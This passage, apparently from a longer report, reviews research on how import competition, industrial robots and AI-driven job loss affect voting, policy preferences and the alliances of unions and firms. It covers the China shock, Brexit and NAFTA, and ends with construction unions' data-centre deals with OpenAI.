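American voters have two main parties to choose from. Most Europeans have more, so their votes show more clearly what kind of politics import competition encourages.

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) covers 76 general elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. For 198 regions, Colantone and Stanig measured the growth of Chinese imports per worker over the two years before each election, weighted by the region's earlier mix of industries. They used Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. They compared only regions voting in the same national election, so a national scandal or recession couldn't drive the result.

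A region at the 75th percentile of import exposure had about €50 more import growth per worker than one at the 25th. This difference raised the vote share of radical-right parties by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5%. Without the instrument, the estimate is about a third as large, at 0.2 points. Colantone and Stanig think this simpler estimate is too low because an economic boom both increases imports and makes voters happier with the government. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the size of the effect depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid.

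They suggest that these parties offered "economic nationalism", a combination of protection from foreign competition, lower taxes and less regulation at home. After the Second World War, Western governments had instead offered a generous welfare state in return for support for open trade. Governments find it harder to fund such a welfare state when capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Voters who no longer expect compensation for losses from trade may prefer a party that promises to block imports. The study shows that exposed regions moved towards such parties, but it doesn't directly test whether voters had stopped expecting compensation.

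Colantone and Stanig (2016) found in *Global Competition and Brexit* that regions with a one-standard-deviation larger import shock between 1990 and 2007 voted about 2 percentage points more for Leave in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The shock ranged from 0.06 in Camden and the City of London to 0.75 in Leicester, according to an LSE post about the research. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%.

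Immigration dominated the campaign, but regions with more immigrants didn't vote more for Leave and, if anything, leaned towards Remain. The published version, *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), reports that the one exception was regions with more immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU, which did vote more for Leave.

Both European studies also looked at individuals and found that service workers in exposed regions moved in the same direction as everyone else, even though Chinese imports don't compete with their work. In the elections study this was also true of public sector workers, and only students seemed unaffected. In Britain, retired people were the exception. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, which means responding to the state of the community or the country instead of one's own finances. Hays, Lim and Spoon write that people whom globalisation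 harms are no more likely than others to favour closed borders, but people who live in regions it harms are.

Section 4 estimated that an AI cascade has directly affected at most about 1% of jobs so far. Even an effect that small could move an election if voting is sociotropic, meaning that voters respond to what happens around them. Many more people could then care about the cascade than lose work to it. The number who care could also be smaller than the number who lose work, because the missing entrants are scattered across many cities and are easier to overlook than a closed factory.

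### NAFTA and the party that signed it

No one politician or party was clearly responsible for the surge in Chinese imports. Presidents and members of both parties had supported closer trade with China, and few voters could have named the law behind the surge. Responsibility was clearer for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which removed most tariffs on Mexican goods from January 1994. The Democratic president Bill Clinton pushed it through Congress against the wishes of the unions that had helped to elect him. Ross Perot had won 19% of the 1992 presidential vote as an independent campaigning against it.

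Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, scored each US county by the tariff protection that its industries enjoyed in 1990, with more weight on industries in which Mexico was a strong exporter. Suppose a county has 1,000 textile workers and 1,000 machinery workers. Mexico's share of world textile exports is twice its share of all exports, and its share of machinery exports is half. The tariffs are 10% on textiles and 2% on machinery. The county's score is:

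(1,000 × 2 × 10 + 1,000 × 0.5 × 2) / (1,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 0.5) = 8.4%

Half the tariffs on Mexican goods went to zero in the first year and nearly all had by 2000, so counties with a lot of tariff protection in 1990 had a lot to lose. Choi and colleagues used an event study, following the counties year by year, which lets readers check whether exposed counties were already in decline before the agreement.

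Employment in the most exposed quarter of counties moved in line with the rest from the mid-1980s to 1993. By 2000 it had fallen 5 to 8 log points relative to the least exposed quarter. People didn't move away, at least through 2008, and extra government benefits offset little of the loss.

The most exposed counties, many of them textile areas in the upper South, had been the most Democratic quarter of the country. They began turning away from the party in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2000s they voted at least as Republican as any other quarter. According to the working paper *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2021), these counties came to give Republicans a majority in House elections.

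Choi and colleagues also used a survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994. Those who favoured limits on imports in 1992 had moved towards the Republicans by 1994, wherever they lived. Few of them can have lost a job to Mexican competition by then, because the tariffs had been falling for less than a year. They seem to have reacted to what the president did and to what they expected to follow. The published paper, *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), reports that the shift was larger among white people, especially men and those without a degree, and among social conservatives.

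In *The political consequences of NAFTA* (American Economic Association, 2024), the economist Gavin Wright distinguishes this early anger from a slower change as factories closed and voters blamed whoever was in power. He adds that Black Southerners did not become Republican.

The contrast with China suggests that a party loses the most support when voters can connect it to the harm. Choi and colleagues suspect that NAFTA's prominence explains why their result is clearer than the mixed results for China. They note that the network evening news covered NAFTA much more than it later covered the easing of trade with China. With only two episodes to compare, this explanation is a reasonable guess.

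### Industrial robots

Imports give politicians a foreign rival to campaign against, while robots usually belong to the worker's own employer. If voters cared mainly about who was to blame, imports and robots should have different political effects.

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used age, sex, education and the region's earlier pattern of employment to predict which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, and combined this with how quickly industries in the country installed robots. If they had used each person's current job, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would have counted as unaffected by robots.

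People who scored as more vulnerable on this measure were more likely to vote for the radical right. They were also more pessimistic about the economy, less satisfied with government and democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. The link to radical-right voting runs in the same direction as for Chinese imports, although radical-right parties campaigned mostly on nation and immigration rather than automation.

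This measure of exposure suits the study of cascades better than the usual one because it uses a worker's job history instead of his present job. It counts a welder who now drives a van as exposed, but it still misses the van driver he displaced.

### Compensation, trade votes and tariffs

Governments can compensate people hurt by imports or restrict the imports. The United States has tried both, and neither the economic nor the electoral results match what a simple theory would predict.

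*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) compared local changes in the president's vote with data on layoffs at individual plants. Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition, particularly to offshoring, than for jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004 the punishment was milder in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to imports.

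That is the main evidence that compensation can soften a political backlash. It isn't conclusive, because workers enter the programme through petitions filed by unions, employers or the workers themselves. Areas with more approved workers may have had better organised unions or more helpful state officials, which could have affected the vote in other ways. In the NAFTA counties, where benefits replaced little of the lost income, assistance didn't stop the swing against the Democrats.

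Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) found that members of Congress from districts hit harder by Chinese imports became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was the same size in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. These members' votes on other subjects didn't change systematically. Up to the Congress elected in 2008, they were also no more likely to face a primary challenge or lose their seats.

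The two findings fit together if the trade votes protected the legislators, or if voters hadn't yet found anyone better to vote for. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but Autor and colleagues' results show that any protection had worn off by 2010. Feigenbaum and Hall's result also explains how import competition could help Republicans even though their party had endorsed free trade since the 1950s. In the districts that mattered, Republican candidates could oppose imports as firmly as Democrats did.

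In 2018 and 2019 President Trump put tariffs on imports from China and many other countries, which retaliated with tariffs on American goods. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024), in *Help for the Heartland?*, measured how exposed each part of the country was to the American tariffs, to the retaliation and to the subsidies the government paid farmers as compensation. The American tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected. Retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming, and the subsidies offset only part of that loss.

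The tariffs still made people in the protected regions less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and elect Republicans to Congress. The economists think voters may have valued the tariffs as an expression of solidarity. Voters could also have misjudged the economic effect or expected the jobs to arrive later.

This result makes the politics of AI harder to forecast. If a visible measure that sides with affected workers can win votes without restoring any work, parties have less reason to choose the measures that would help most. Voters could reward a workplace AI rule that doesn't help workers and overlook a good retraining scheme.

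### Economic loss or identity

Researchers broadly agree that import competition changed votes. They disagree more about why people responded as they did.

Some explanations focus on public money. Trade shocks reduce local tax revenue and increase claims for government benefits, so groups may compete harder for what is left. White voters might then look to conservative Republicans, and minority voters to liberal Democrats, to protect their share, which fits the split by race.

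Other economists emphasise identity. In models by Grossman and Helpman and by Gennaioli and Tabellini, a shock leads people to identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group. They then want protection from foreigners more than they want redistribution. This also fits the split by race, and it explains why workers who had lost out would vote for parties that promise a smaller welfare state.

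Autor and colleagues can't definitively separate the two explanations. They point out that only the identity models directly predict the increased support for protectionism that Feigenbaum and Hall found. This seems weak evidence for identity, because a furniture worker has a financial reason to want a tariff on chairs regardless of how he sees himself.

When Colantone and Stanig added people's attitudes to immigration to their analysis of the Brexit referendum, those attitudes strongly predicted the Leave vote and the import shock predicted very little. But attitudes to immigration were worse where the import shock had been larger, and had no clear relation to how many immigrants lived nearby. If imports soured attitudes, and attitudes moved votes, then holding attitudes constant hides the effect of imports. The survey measured attitudes just before the referendum, so it can't rule out that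 exposed regions were more hostile to immigration before the imports arrived.

*The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig 2019) treats economic and cultural explanations as partly competing and partly complementary. The NAFTA results support that view. Opposition to the agreement moved people away from the Democrats most if they were also socially conservative and so already had a reason to leave. People may change parties when they suffer an economic loss but choose the new party based on their other beliefs. The next section covers how individuals experience a loss of status and whom they blame for it.

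### Media, parties and the national result

Local media and parties could contribute to a shock's political effects or merely reflect them. Most of the shift to Fox News came before Republicans gained House seats, as one would expect if the channel helped turn lost jobs into conservative votes. Autor and colleagues interpret the shift more cautiously, as a sign that people in exposed places wanted conservative news.

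Election results also depend on what parties offer. Some electoral systems make it hard for small parties to win seats, so voters who want a radical-right party may not have one worth voting for. Colantone and Stanig argue that this would make their estimates too low. American politicians had their own incentive to stir up divisive issues, because these bring out core supporters and donors. Turnout and donations rose in exposed districts, which is consistent with this, although a close race would also raise both.

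The largest gap in this research is between local and national results. The estimate for House seats describes how exposed districts moved relative to others, and the country as a whole may not have moved by the corresponding amount. Applied to the average rise in import penetration of 0.71 points, the estimate implies that the chance of a Republican win rose by 17 points in the average district, or about 74 seats between 2002 and 2010. Republicans actually went from 229 seats to 242, so other forces would have to have reduced their gain by about 60 seats, which is hard to believe.

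Autor and colleagues estimate that if the China shock between 2000 and 2014 had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. They call the scenario restrictive because it assumes that imports affected the election only through each place's own vote. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided the result.

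Trade explains little of the variation among US counties in how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 2000 and 2016. The change had a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the difference between a more and a less exposed county accounts for 1 point. In Western Europe, the average import shock corresponds to about 1 of the radical right's 5 points of support.

Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) review this literature to ask how far globalisation caused the backlash against it. The evidence supports a contribution large enough to decide close contests but too small to explain the broader rise of nationalist parties or the polarisation of Congress, which began in the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think trade had a large political effect relative to its economic size because the losses fell on particular towns and on men without degrees. They note that new technology,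 by contrast, has affected professionals in wealthy cities as well as factory workers, which makes the losers harder to identify and organise.

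## What downgraded workers want and whom they blame

Only studies of individuals, not election results for whole districts, can show which people changed their minds and what they wanted instead. A cascade would create two groups of losers, the graduates who take less skilled jobs and the clerks they displace. Research on similar workers suggests that both groups would want help with their incomes but would probably leave the mainstream parties in different directions. It also suggests that people who hear of machines taking jobs often ask for action against foreigners.

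### What each group loses and can see

A graduate who moves down to a less skilled job loses pay and the career she expected, and the loss can last for years. *The Scarring Effect of Graduate Underemployment* (2024) covers 67,000 people who took first degrees in the UK in 2013. Those who were underemployed six months after graduating were 24 percentage points more likely to be underemployed three years later than those who had started in graduate jobs.

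Many of the graduates NPR interviewed in 2026 thought AI was making their job search harder. Any one of them may be wrong about her own case, but she can blame AI and the companies that sell it, and a workplace AI rule that kept junior posts open to people would directly address her complaint.

The clerk's loss is harder to see, even for her. Routine jobs often disappear through what an LSE post on European workers calls "natural turnover", in which more people leave and fewer join, and only a minority of routine workers end up unemployed. A school leaver who applies to an insurance office and hears nothing back misses out on a job without being laid off. She probably won't learn that the successful applicant had a degree, and even if she does, she will have no obvious reason to connect that person's application to a bank's AI system.

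Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, a larger group than the downgraded workers, have mostly kept their jobs since 2022, but with smaller raises than other workers. Research on earlier automation suggests that they may react to the cascade more strongly when they vote than the downgraded workers do, even though they are not part of it.

### Fearing a fall and falling

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied routine workers, who still make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. He used repeated surveys of the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to track who stayed in routine work, who left it by one of three routes, and how their political support changed.

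People who leave routine jobs differ from those who stay, and their earlier circumstances may affect both their careers and their votes. Kurer therefore used a marginal structural model, which gives more weight to people whose job moves were unlikely given their history. This makes leavers and stayers more comparable, as long as the surveys recorded those circumstances.

Support for conservative parties, and especially right-wing populist ones, came from people who felt they were slipping down the social hierarchy, not from unemployment or acute hardship. Kurer argues that people who "survive" in a shrinking occupation worry about their status and are drawn to nostalgic, socially conservative politics, while people who lose their jobs want economic help. In an earlier version of the paper, he reports that support for these parties faded once voters left routine work, whether they moved to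 something better or worse, and concludes that a shrinking middle need not help right-wing populists in the long run.

If the same holds in a cascade, a clerk displaced by a graduate would want money or a job, while the colleagues who keep their jobs and see each new recruit arrive with a degree would be more open to the populist right. Compensation would then go to people who weren't drawn to the populist right in the first place. Kurer similarly suggests that traditional welfare policy might not stop populist right parties.

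Some evidence goes against the idea that insecurity changes people's values. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) finds no significant authoritarian turn among routine workers in a British panel from 1991 to 2008, contrary to its hypothesis. Workers could still change their votes without changing their values. For example, the voters who left the Democrats after NAFTA were often already socially conservative. The British data also end before the country had a large populist-right party, so they can't show how these voters would have responded to one.

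Many people at the bottom of a cascade may not vote. According to Häusermann (2019), insecure contracts and unemployment in Europe are most common among service workers, who mostly abstain, while the populist right draws on skilled and routine manufacturing workers. She argues that researchers have therefore been wrong to treat insecure workers as the core of the populist right. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) found that turnout fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in those more exposed to imports. A clerk who ends up working warehouse shifts may therefore have little influence on AI policy, even if she has strong views about it.

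### Graduates who fall short

Very little research looks directly at overqualification and politics. The closest is a study of people who do worse than their upbringing led them to expect. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) used a long-running German household survey and a machine-learning model to predict each person's occupational status from their father's education and job and their own gender, age, childhood region and school grades. They then subtracted the prediction from the status the person actually reached.

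Kurer and van Staalduinen use "status discordance" to mean the gap between a person's actual and predicted status. On an invented 100-point scale, a lawyer's son with good grades might have a predicted status of 70. If he becomes a clerk with a status of 40, the gap is −30. People with a negative gap were more likely to abstain, less likely to identify with mainstream parties and more likely to support radical ones.

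Among downwardly mobile people, graduates leaned towards the radical left and those without degrees towards the radical right, according to *As Voters Feel Left Behind, the Far-Right Becomes More Appealing*, Young's summary of the research for the American Political Science Association. Kurer and van Staalduinen had predicted roughly this. A machinist's son can want the economy of his father's time back, because it gave people like his father a decent living. A lawyer's daughter in a badly paid arts job has less reason to want that economy back and more reason to want a different economic system.

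This measure doesn't quite capture skill downgrading. A cleaner's daughter who gets a degree and then works as a clerk is overqualified, but she may have done as well as the model predicted, or better. If her degree raised her hopes, the model misses part of her disappointment. The measure will therefore miss many overqualified first-generation graduates.

*Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) examines fear of job loss rather than actual outcomes. It uses OECD survey data on 23,420 people in 27 countries, including the United States, who were working or wanted to. The survey asked how likely they thought it was that a machine or software, including AI, would take over their job within five years. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought this likely or very likely. The survey took place in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release,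 so the graduates' worries predate the technology that now threatens them most.

Graduates who felt replaceable were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a populist right party. They were about 2 points less likely to support the left, though this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Among non-graduates, feeling replaceable made no significant difference to support for the populist right, and the estimate was slightly negative.

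Three points is a modest effect. If a third of graduates feel replaceable, that adds about 1 point to the populist right's support among all graduates. If that share doubled, and the newly worried reacted as the others did, support would rise by about 1 more point. The survey also interviewed each person only once, so the link may partly run the other way, with some people becoming pessimistic about their jobs because they already followed populist politicians.

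Knotz finds that worried graduates move right, while Kurer and van Staalduinen find that disappointed ones move left. Both results could hold, because a graduate who fears losing a good job resembles Kurer's routine workers, who cling to jobs in shrinking occupations. A graduate already working as a server at parties has less status left to defend. This is only a conjecture, because the studies differ in countries, years and how they group political parties. If it's right, a cascade would move downgraded graduates to the left and professionals who fear downgrading to the right.

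Knotz also asked what remedies people wanted. Compared with other graduates, those who felt replaceable were more supportive of compensation, such as more generous unemployment benefits or a tax on robots, and less supportive of spending on training and universities. Earlier research had found the same preferences among vulnerable workers without degrees. Training takes years and might not lead to a job, while benefits arrive at once. Wanting compensation moved worried graduates towards the left, but something else moved them away by about as much. Knotz suspects it was a more authoritarian outlook, which his survey didn't measure.

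### The same layoffs with different causes

People's views on what should be done about lost jobs depend heavily on what they think caused the losses. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) showed this with a 2018 online experiment on 5,685 Americans. Participants read a short news article about a garment plant with 900 workers. In six versions, the plant faced closure and a spokesman gave a different reason in each. A control version described the plant's annual plans and mentioned no job losses.

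Everyone then chose one of three federal responses: nothing, financial help for workers who lost their jobs, or limits on garment imports. The table gives the estimated percentage who chose import limits, adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. The last two columns cover firm supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016 and leave out people who only leaned toward a candidate.

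| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| New technology | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Falling demand | 15 | 9 | 29 |
| Bad management | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Production moves to France | 23 | 14 | 45 |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29 | 16 | 56 |
| Cambodia, with labour abuses | 29 | 19 | 50 |

The workers lost the same jobs in every version of the scenario. Changing the country named from France to Cambodia raised support for import limits by 6 points. Support still rose by 5 points when technology was to blame, although a tariff does not stop a machine from replacing a garment worker.

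Financial help was the most popular choice throughout, at about 70% in the control group, and news of layoffs barely changed that. Bad management was the only cause of layoffs that clearly raised support for financial help. A tariff helps the owners as well as the workers, and Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward managers who had failed.

Stories about production moving abroad raised support for import limits by about 20 points, both among people without a degree and among those with a two-year or four-year degree. Among people with postgraduate degrees, the rise was 8 points and not statistically significant. Someone with a two-year or four-year degree who becomes a clerk may therefore be as open to blaming foreign competition as the clerk she replaces.

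Participants in the experiment could not choose to restrict the technology, which is an important limit for questions about AI. Some of those who asked for tariffs after reading about machines may have wanted to stop the machines and picked the closest option. Participants also had nothing at stake because the town was fictional, and the sample, recruited from an online marketplace for small tasks, was younger and better educated than the country's population.

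### From machines to foreigners

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) tested whether people want to restrict technology after reading that it displaces workers. In the survey experiment, Republicans who read this became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to want higher tariffs. People in both parties remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself. Wu argues that Americans like technology even when they worry about their jobs, so they try to protect workers by targeting groups they already dislike.

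Telling people the facts doesn't seem to redirect their anger either. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat from automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that their views on immigration and trade didn't change. The information also didn't raise support for policies that would prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard. Zhang and Wu disagree on whether news about automation increases hostility to foreigners, but neither found that such news made people want to deal with the technology.

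Fear of automation seems to have little effect on how people choose between candidates. IFOW's *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences* summarises American research by Heinrich and Witko, which found that, setting party aside, candidates who prioritised jobs or the economy did not necessarily gain support, however aware voters were of the threat to their own work. The Democrats' reputation for helping workers and the unemployed won them little extra support from the people most exposed to automation.

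In all these experiments, participants were told that a machine was involved. A clerk who loses out to a graduate usually gets no such explanation. To blame AI, she would have to know that a graduate got the job, that the graduate had wanted to be an analyst, and that a bank had stopped hiring analysts because of AI. If she had an even chance of learning each fact, given the ones before it, she would have a one-in-eight chance of learning all three. The real chance is probably lower, since even economists with payroll records for millions of workers can't yet establish that AI is why employers stopped hiring for such jobs.

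If she is angry, she could therefore blame almost anyone. In a town with many immigrants, she may blame them. A graduate in the same position has heard AI companies' chief executives forecast the loss of entry-level office jobs, and can suspect them without reading any research. Link 4 is therefore much stronger for the top of the cascade than for the bottom.

These studies may also understate how readily people would now blame technology. Di Tella and Rodrik's participants read about garment machinery in 2018, and Zhang's experiments date from 2019 or earlier. AI has a handful of well-known companies behind it, which machinery rarely had, and people can more easily be angry at a company than at a machine.

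### What people want from AI rules

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a more recent survey with direct questions about AI. The 24,493 respondents were in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe. Fieldwork began in spring 2024, and the answers predate the public arguments of autumn 2026 about slowing down the most advanced AI.

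A majority of people surveyed in all 11 countries supported creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. This support may not be strong, because the question didn't mention any drawbacks and people can favour a regulator without caring enough to change their vote. Such an authority could enforce frontier safety rules, workplace AI rules or both.

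Questions about AI at work were more informative. The survey described different outcomes for jobs and profits and asked how strictly governments should regulate AI in each case. Demand for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected opinion across the whole political spectrum. Supporters of radical-right parties responded to job losses as much as anyone.

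People seem to have weighed the lost jobs against what the economy gained. If they had mainly wanted to punish greedy employers, they should have been strictest when firms profited from the layoffs. If this is how people judge layoffs, employers could weaken support for workplace AI rules by pointing to profits and new jobs.

Focusing on the total number of jobs would make a cascade easy to overlook. If AI removes 100 analyst jobs and the economy adds 100 jobs in care homes and warehouses, the total hasn't changed, and many voters might see no need for strict rules. But the graduates who held the analyst jobs would still have moved to lower-skilled work, and some of the people they displaced might be out of work. A question about the number of jobs doesn't measure concern about their quality.

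The result also differs from Wu's finding that Americans were reluctant to restrict technology, perhaps partly because the questions differed. Limiting how an employer uses AI to cut staff sounds much milder than limiting technology, and a rule with exceptions for firms that create jobs is milder still. Politicians who want workplace AI rules would probably do better to describe them as rules for employers.

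### Allies or rivals

Some writers expect shared insecurity to bring graduates and other workers together. An opinion essay in UnHerd (2026) argues that office workers are about to learn what factory towns learned earlier, and describes a non-partisan "AI Populism" in which "Humanists" oppose "Tech Accelerationists". Its main evidence is local opposition to data centres. As the essay says, those protests are happening without mass job losses, so they show that people of different parties can unite over power bills and water, but not whether they would unite over a cascade.

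The case for an alliance between graduates and non-graduates rests mostly on what they want. Similar shares of both groups fear replacement, and in both, those who do prefer compensation to training. Knotz suggests that discontent in rich democracies might increasingly come from both groups. The alliance he describes would favour authoritarian politics, but his figures support this only for graduates, because fear of replacement didn't raise support for the populist right among non-graduates as a whole.

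The groups also describe their losses differently. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* reports on Europeans who compared their money, political power and social status today with 25 years ago. People who felt they had lost ground were more likely to support populist parties. Those on the right more often felt they had lost political influence, while those on the left more often felt they had lost respect. If downgraded graduates lean left and displaced clerks lean right, a campaign about one of these losses may have little appeal for the other group.

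Whether the material interests of graduates and non-graduates conflict depends on the rule. A rule that kept junior analyst jobs open would help both groups, even though it seems to be for graduates. In the 100-person example, restoring the original price of cognitive work would move about five graduates out of routine jobs and bring eight non-graduates back into work, so non-graduates would gain all of the extra employment.

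A ban on requiring degrees for clerical jobs, or a hiring subsidy for school leavers, would set the graduate and the clerk against each other, at least until the graduate found a better job. Compensation can divide them too, depending on its form. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so a laid-off clerk may qualify, but a new graduate who never got a first job usually won't. Student debt relief would help the graduate but not the clerk.

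A clerk who never learns who got the job can't resent that person. Resentment is more likely inside workplaces, where staff without degrees see graduates arrive and perhaps win the promotions they had expected. But working together could also reduce resentment, since people who share a manager and a pay scale also share complaints. Di Tella and Rodrik's participants heard only about machines, managers, customers and foreign factories, so their answers can't show which reaction is more common.

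Their design could be adapted to find out. Participants would read that an insurance office had stopped hiring school leavers. One version would say only that, a second would add that graduates were getting the jobs, and a third would also explain that the graduates had come because banks now used AI instead of junior analysts. The choices would include financial help, limits on AI at work, limits on immigration and a ban on degree requirements. If non-graduates asked for limits on AI only after reading the third version, their support would depend on being told how AI had affected hiring at the office.

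## How unions, professions and firms choose sides

Graduates and clerks can vote on their grievances, but unions, professional bodies and firms do most of the lobbying over rules on work and technology. Trade economists have two models that predict which groups will side with each other. In one, workers move easily between industries, so people divide by class or skill. In the other, workers can't move, so workers and owners in one industry unite against those in another. Both models fit AI less well than trade, because employers buy AI but compete with imports.

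### Class against class, or industry against industry

The economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson worked out in 1941 who gains from trade when workers can move freely between industries. Suppose a country makes aircraft parts and coats. A part takes two hours of graduate work and one hour of non-graduate work, and a coat takes one hour of graduate work and two of non-graduate work. Both sell for $60, and competition keeps each price equal to the wage bill:

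- aircraft part: 2*g* + *n* = 60
- coat: *g* + 2*n* = 60

Graduates (*g*) and non-graduates (*n*) both earn $20 an hour. Imports then cut the price of a coat from $60 to $54. Both equations now hold only if graduates earn $22 and non-graduates $16. The 10% fall in the price of coats has cut non-graduates' pay by 20%. Their pay falls in aircraft factories too, because people leaving coat-making look for work there.

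Rogowski (1987), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, turned this result into a theory of politics by assuming that people who gain from a change try to speed it up while the losers try to stop it, and that a group that gets richer also gains political influence. Owners of whichever factors a country has in abundance (land, labour or capital) then oppose owners of the scarce ones. Rogowski called his historical evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Because the theory puts all workers in one group, it can't describe a conflict between graduates and clerks, so some other writers separate skilled from unskilled labour.

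The other model, which economists call Ricardo-Viner, assumes that some workers and machines can't leave their industry. Each coat now brings in $6 less for coat workers and factory owners to share, while aircraft workers keep their pay and buy cheaper coats. So a coat machinist has the same reason as her employer to want a tariff, while an aircraft machinist has a reason to oppose it.

Hiscox (2001), in *Class Versus Industry Cleavages*, argued that each model fits some periods better than others. He measured how easily workers could move between industries by comparing pay, since large gaps shouldn't last if workers can go where the pay is better. In six Western countries, the gaps shrank during the nineteenth century and widened again in the twentieth, most sharply in the United States and Britain after the 1940s. Trade politics broadly followed this pattern. British workers and capitalists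 campaigned together for free trade against landowners in the nineteenth century, whereas American industries lobbied separately for their own tariffs in 1930. Hiscox (2002), in *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility*, used votes in Congress on trade laws to make the same argument.

Hiscox acknowledges that pay gaps are an imperfect measure because they also reflect differences in skill and wage bargaining. In Sweden, where unions and employers bargained nationally, the gaps stayed small, so a steelworker who lost his job had less to lose than an American one, whose pay was much further above the national average. The size of that loss probably predicts political behaviour better than whether the worker could find another job at all.

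### Where a cascade leaves the two models

In a skill downgrading cascade, workers can change industries easily but lose a lot of pay. A would-be analyst can move from banking to a clerk's job in insurance in a week, as the class model assumes, but the insurer won't pay her for knowing how to value a bond. Her skill is tied to an occupation, so analysts in banks, insurers and supermarkets share an interest in protecting the wages it earns.

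The class model treats class membership as fixed, but a cascade moves people between classes. Once the graduate becomes a clerk, she gains when clerical pay rises. She may still hope to leave, and research on disappointed graduates suggests that her politics will differ from her colleagues', but under the model she shares their interests in pay and conditions.

The industry model needs a bigger correction. Imported coats hurt the factory owner as well as the machinist, but a bank that replaces junior analysts with AI expects to profit. We should therefore expect workers and owners to stay united only when AI brings the whole industry more business, as it has in construction, or when AI products compete with the whole industry, as they do with some publishers. In banks and call centres, the model gives workers no reason to expect help from their employer.

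Hiscox also criticises the textbook view that immobility is only a short-run problem because everybody moves in the end. People can organise to protect their incomes instead of moving. In a cascade, the workers with the most to defend are still in their jobs, while those who have moved down have already lost what a campaign would protect. Campaigns to defend an occupation are therefore likely to come from its experienced members and reflect their priorities.

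### Why some groups organise and others don't

Both models predict what people want, but a group with a common interest still has to organise before it can lobby (Oatley 2019, *A Society-Centered Approach to Trade Politics*). The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise much more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

Suppose a state considers a rule that would keep 1,000 junior posts open each year, each worth $20,000 to the person who gets it. The rule would also cost a single AI company $20 million in lost sales, which equals the total gain. If 20,000 graduates compete for the posts, each gains $1,000 on average, and helping the campaign doesn't improve her own chance of getting a post. The company bears the whole loss, so it would readily spend $2 million to avoid it. Clerks in less skilled jobs would gain from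 the rule too, but few of them would know.

Olson's solution was for organisations to offer members something that outsiders can't get. Construction unions do this by connecting members to jobs. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) that members rely on the union for this, and live on unemployment benefit when there is no construction. A graduate who has sent 450 applications doesn't belong to any organisation that could do something similar for her.

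Small groups can still lose. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, despite opposition from companies and unions. Voting takes little effort, and residents can see exactly which project they are voting on, whereas a skill downgrading cascade gives them no specific project to vote against.

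### Construction unions and their new allies

Construction is the closest American match to the industry model. On 11 March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with over 3 million members in the United States and Canada, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Its subjects include training and labour standards, as well as policy and "project entitlement", meaning permission to build (NABTU, 2026). A labour agreement followed on 20 April for the Stargate campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Saline Township, Michigan. NABTU puts the construction workforce there at more than 2,500 (*North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). Microsoft expanded its partnership with the alliance the next day (*Putting AI to work with the building trades*, 2026).

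In the unions' bargain with tech companies, the work matters far more than the training money. OpenAI committed $1.5 million to training, according to GBCA, a contractors' association, while NABTU's unions and their contractors already spend over $2.5 billion a year on it. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that data centres account for at least half the hours worked by members of an electricians' local around Washington, DC, and at least 40% in central Ohio's building trades. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of over 200.

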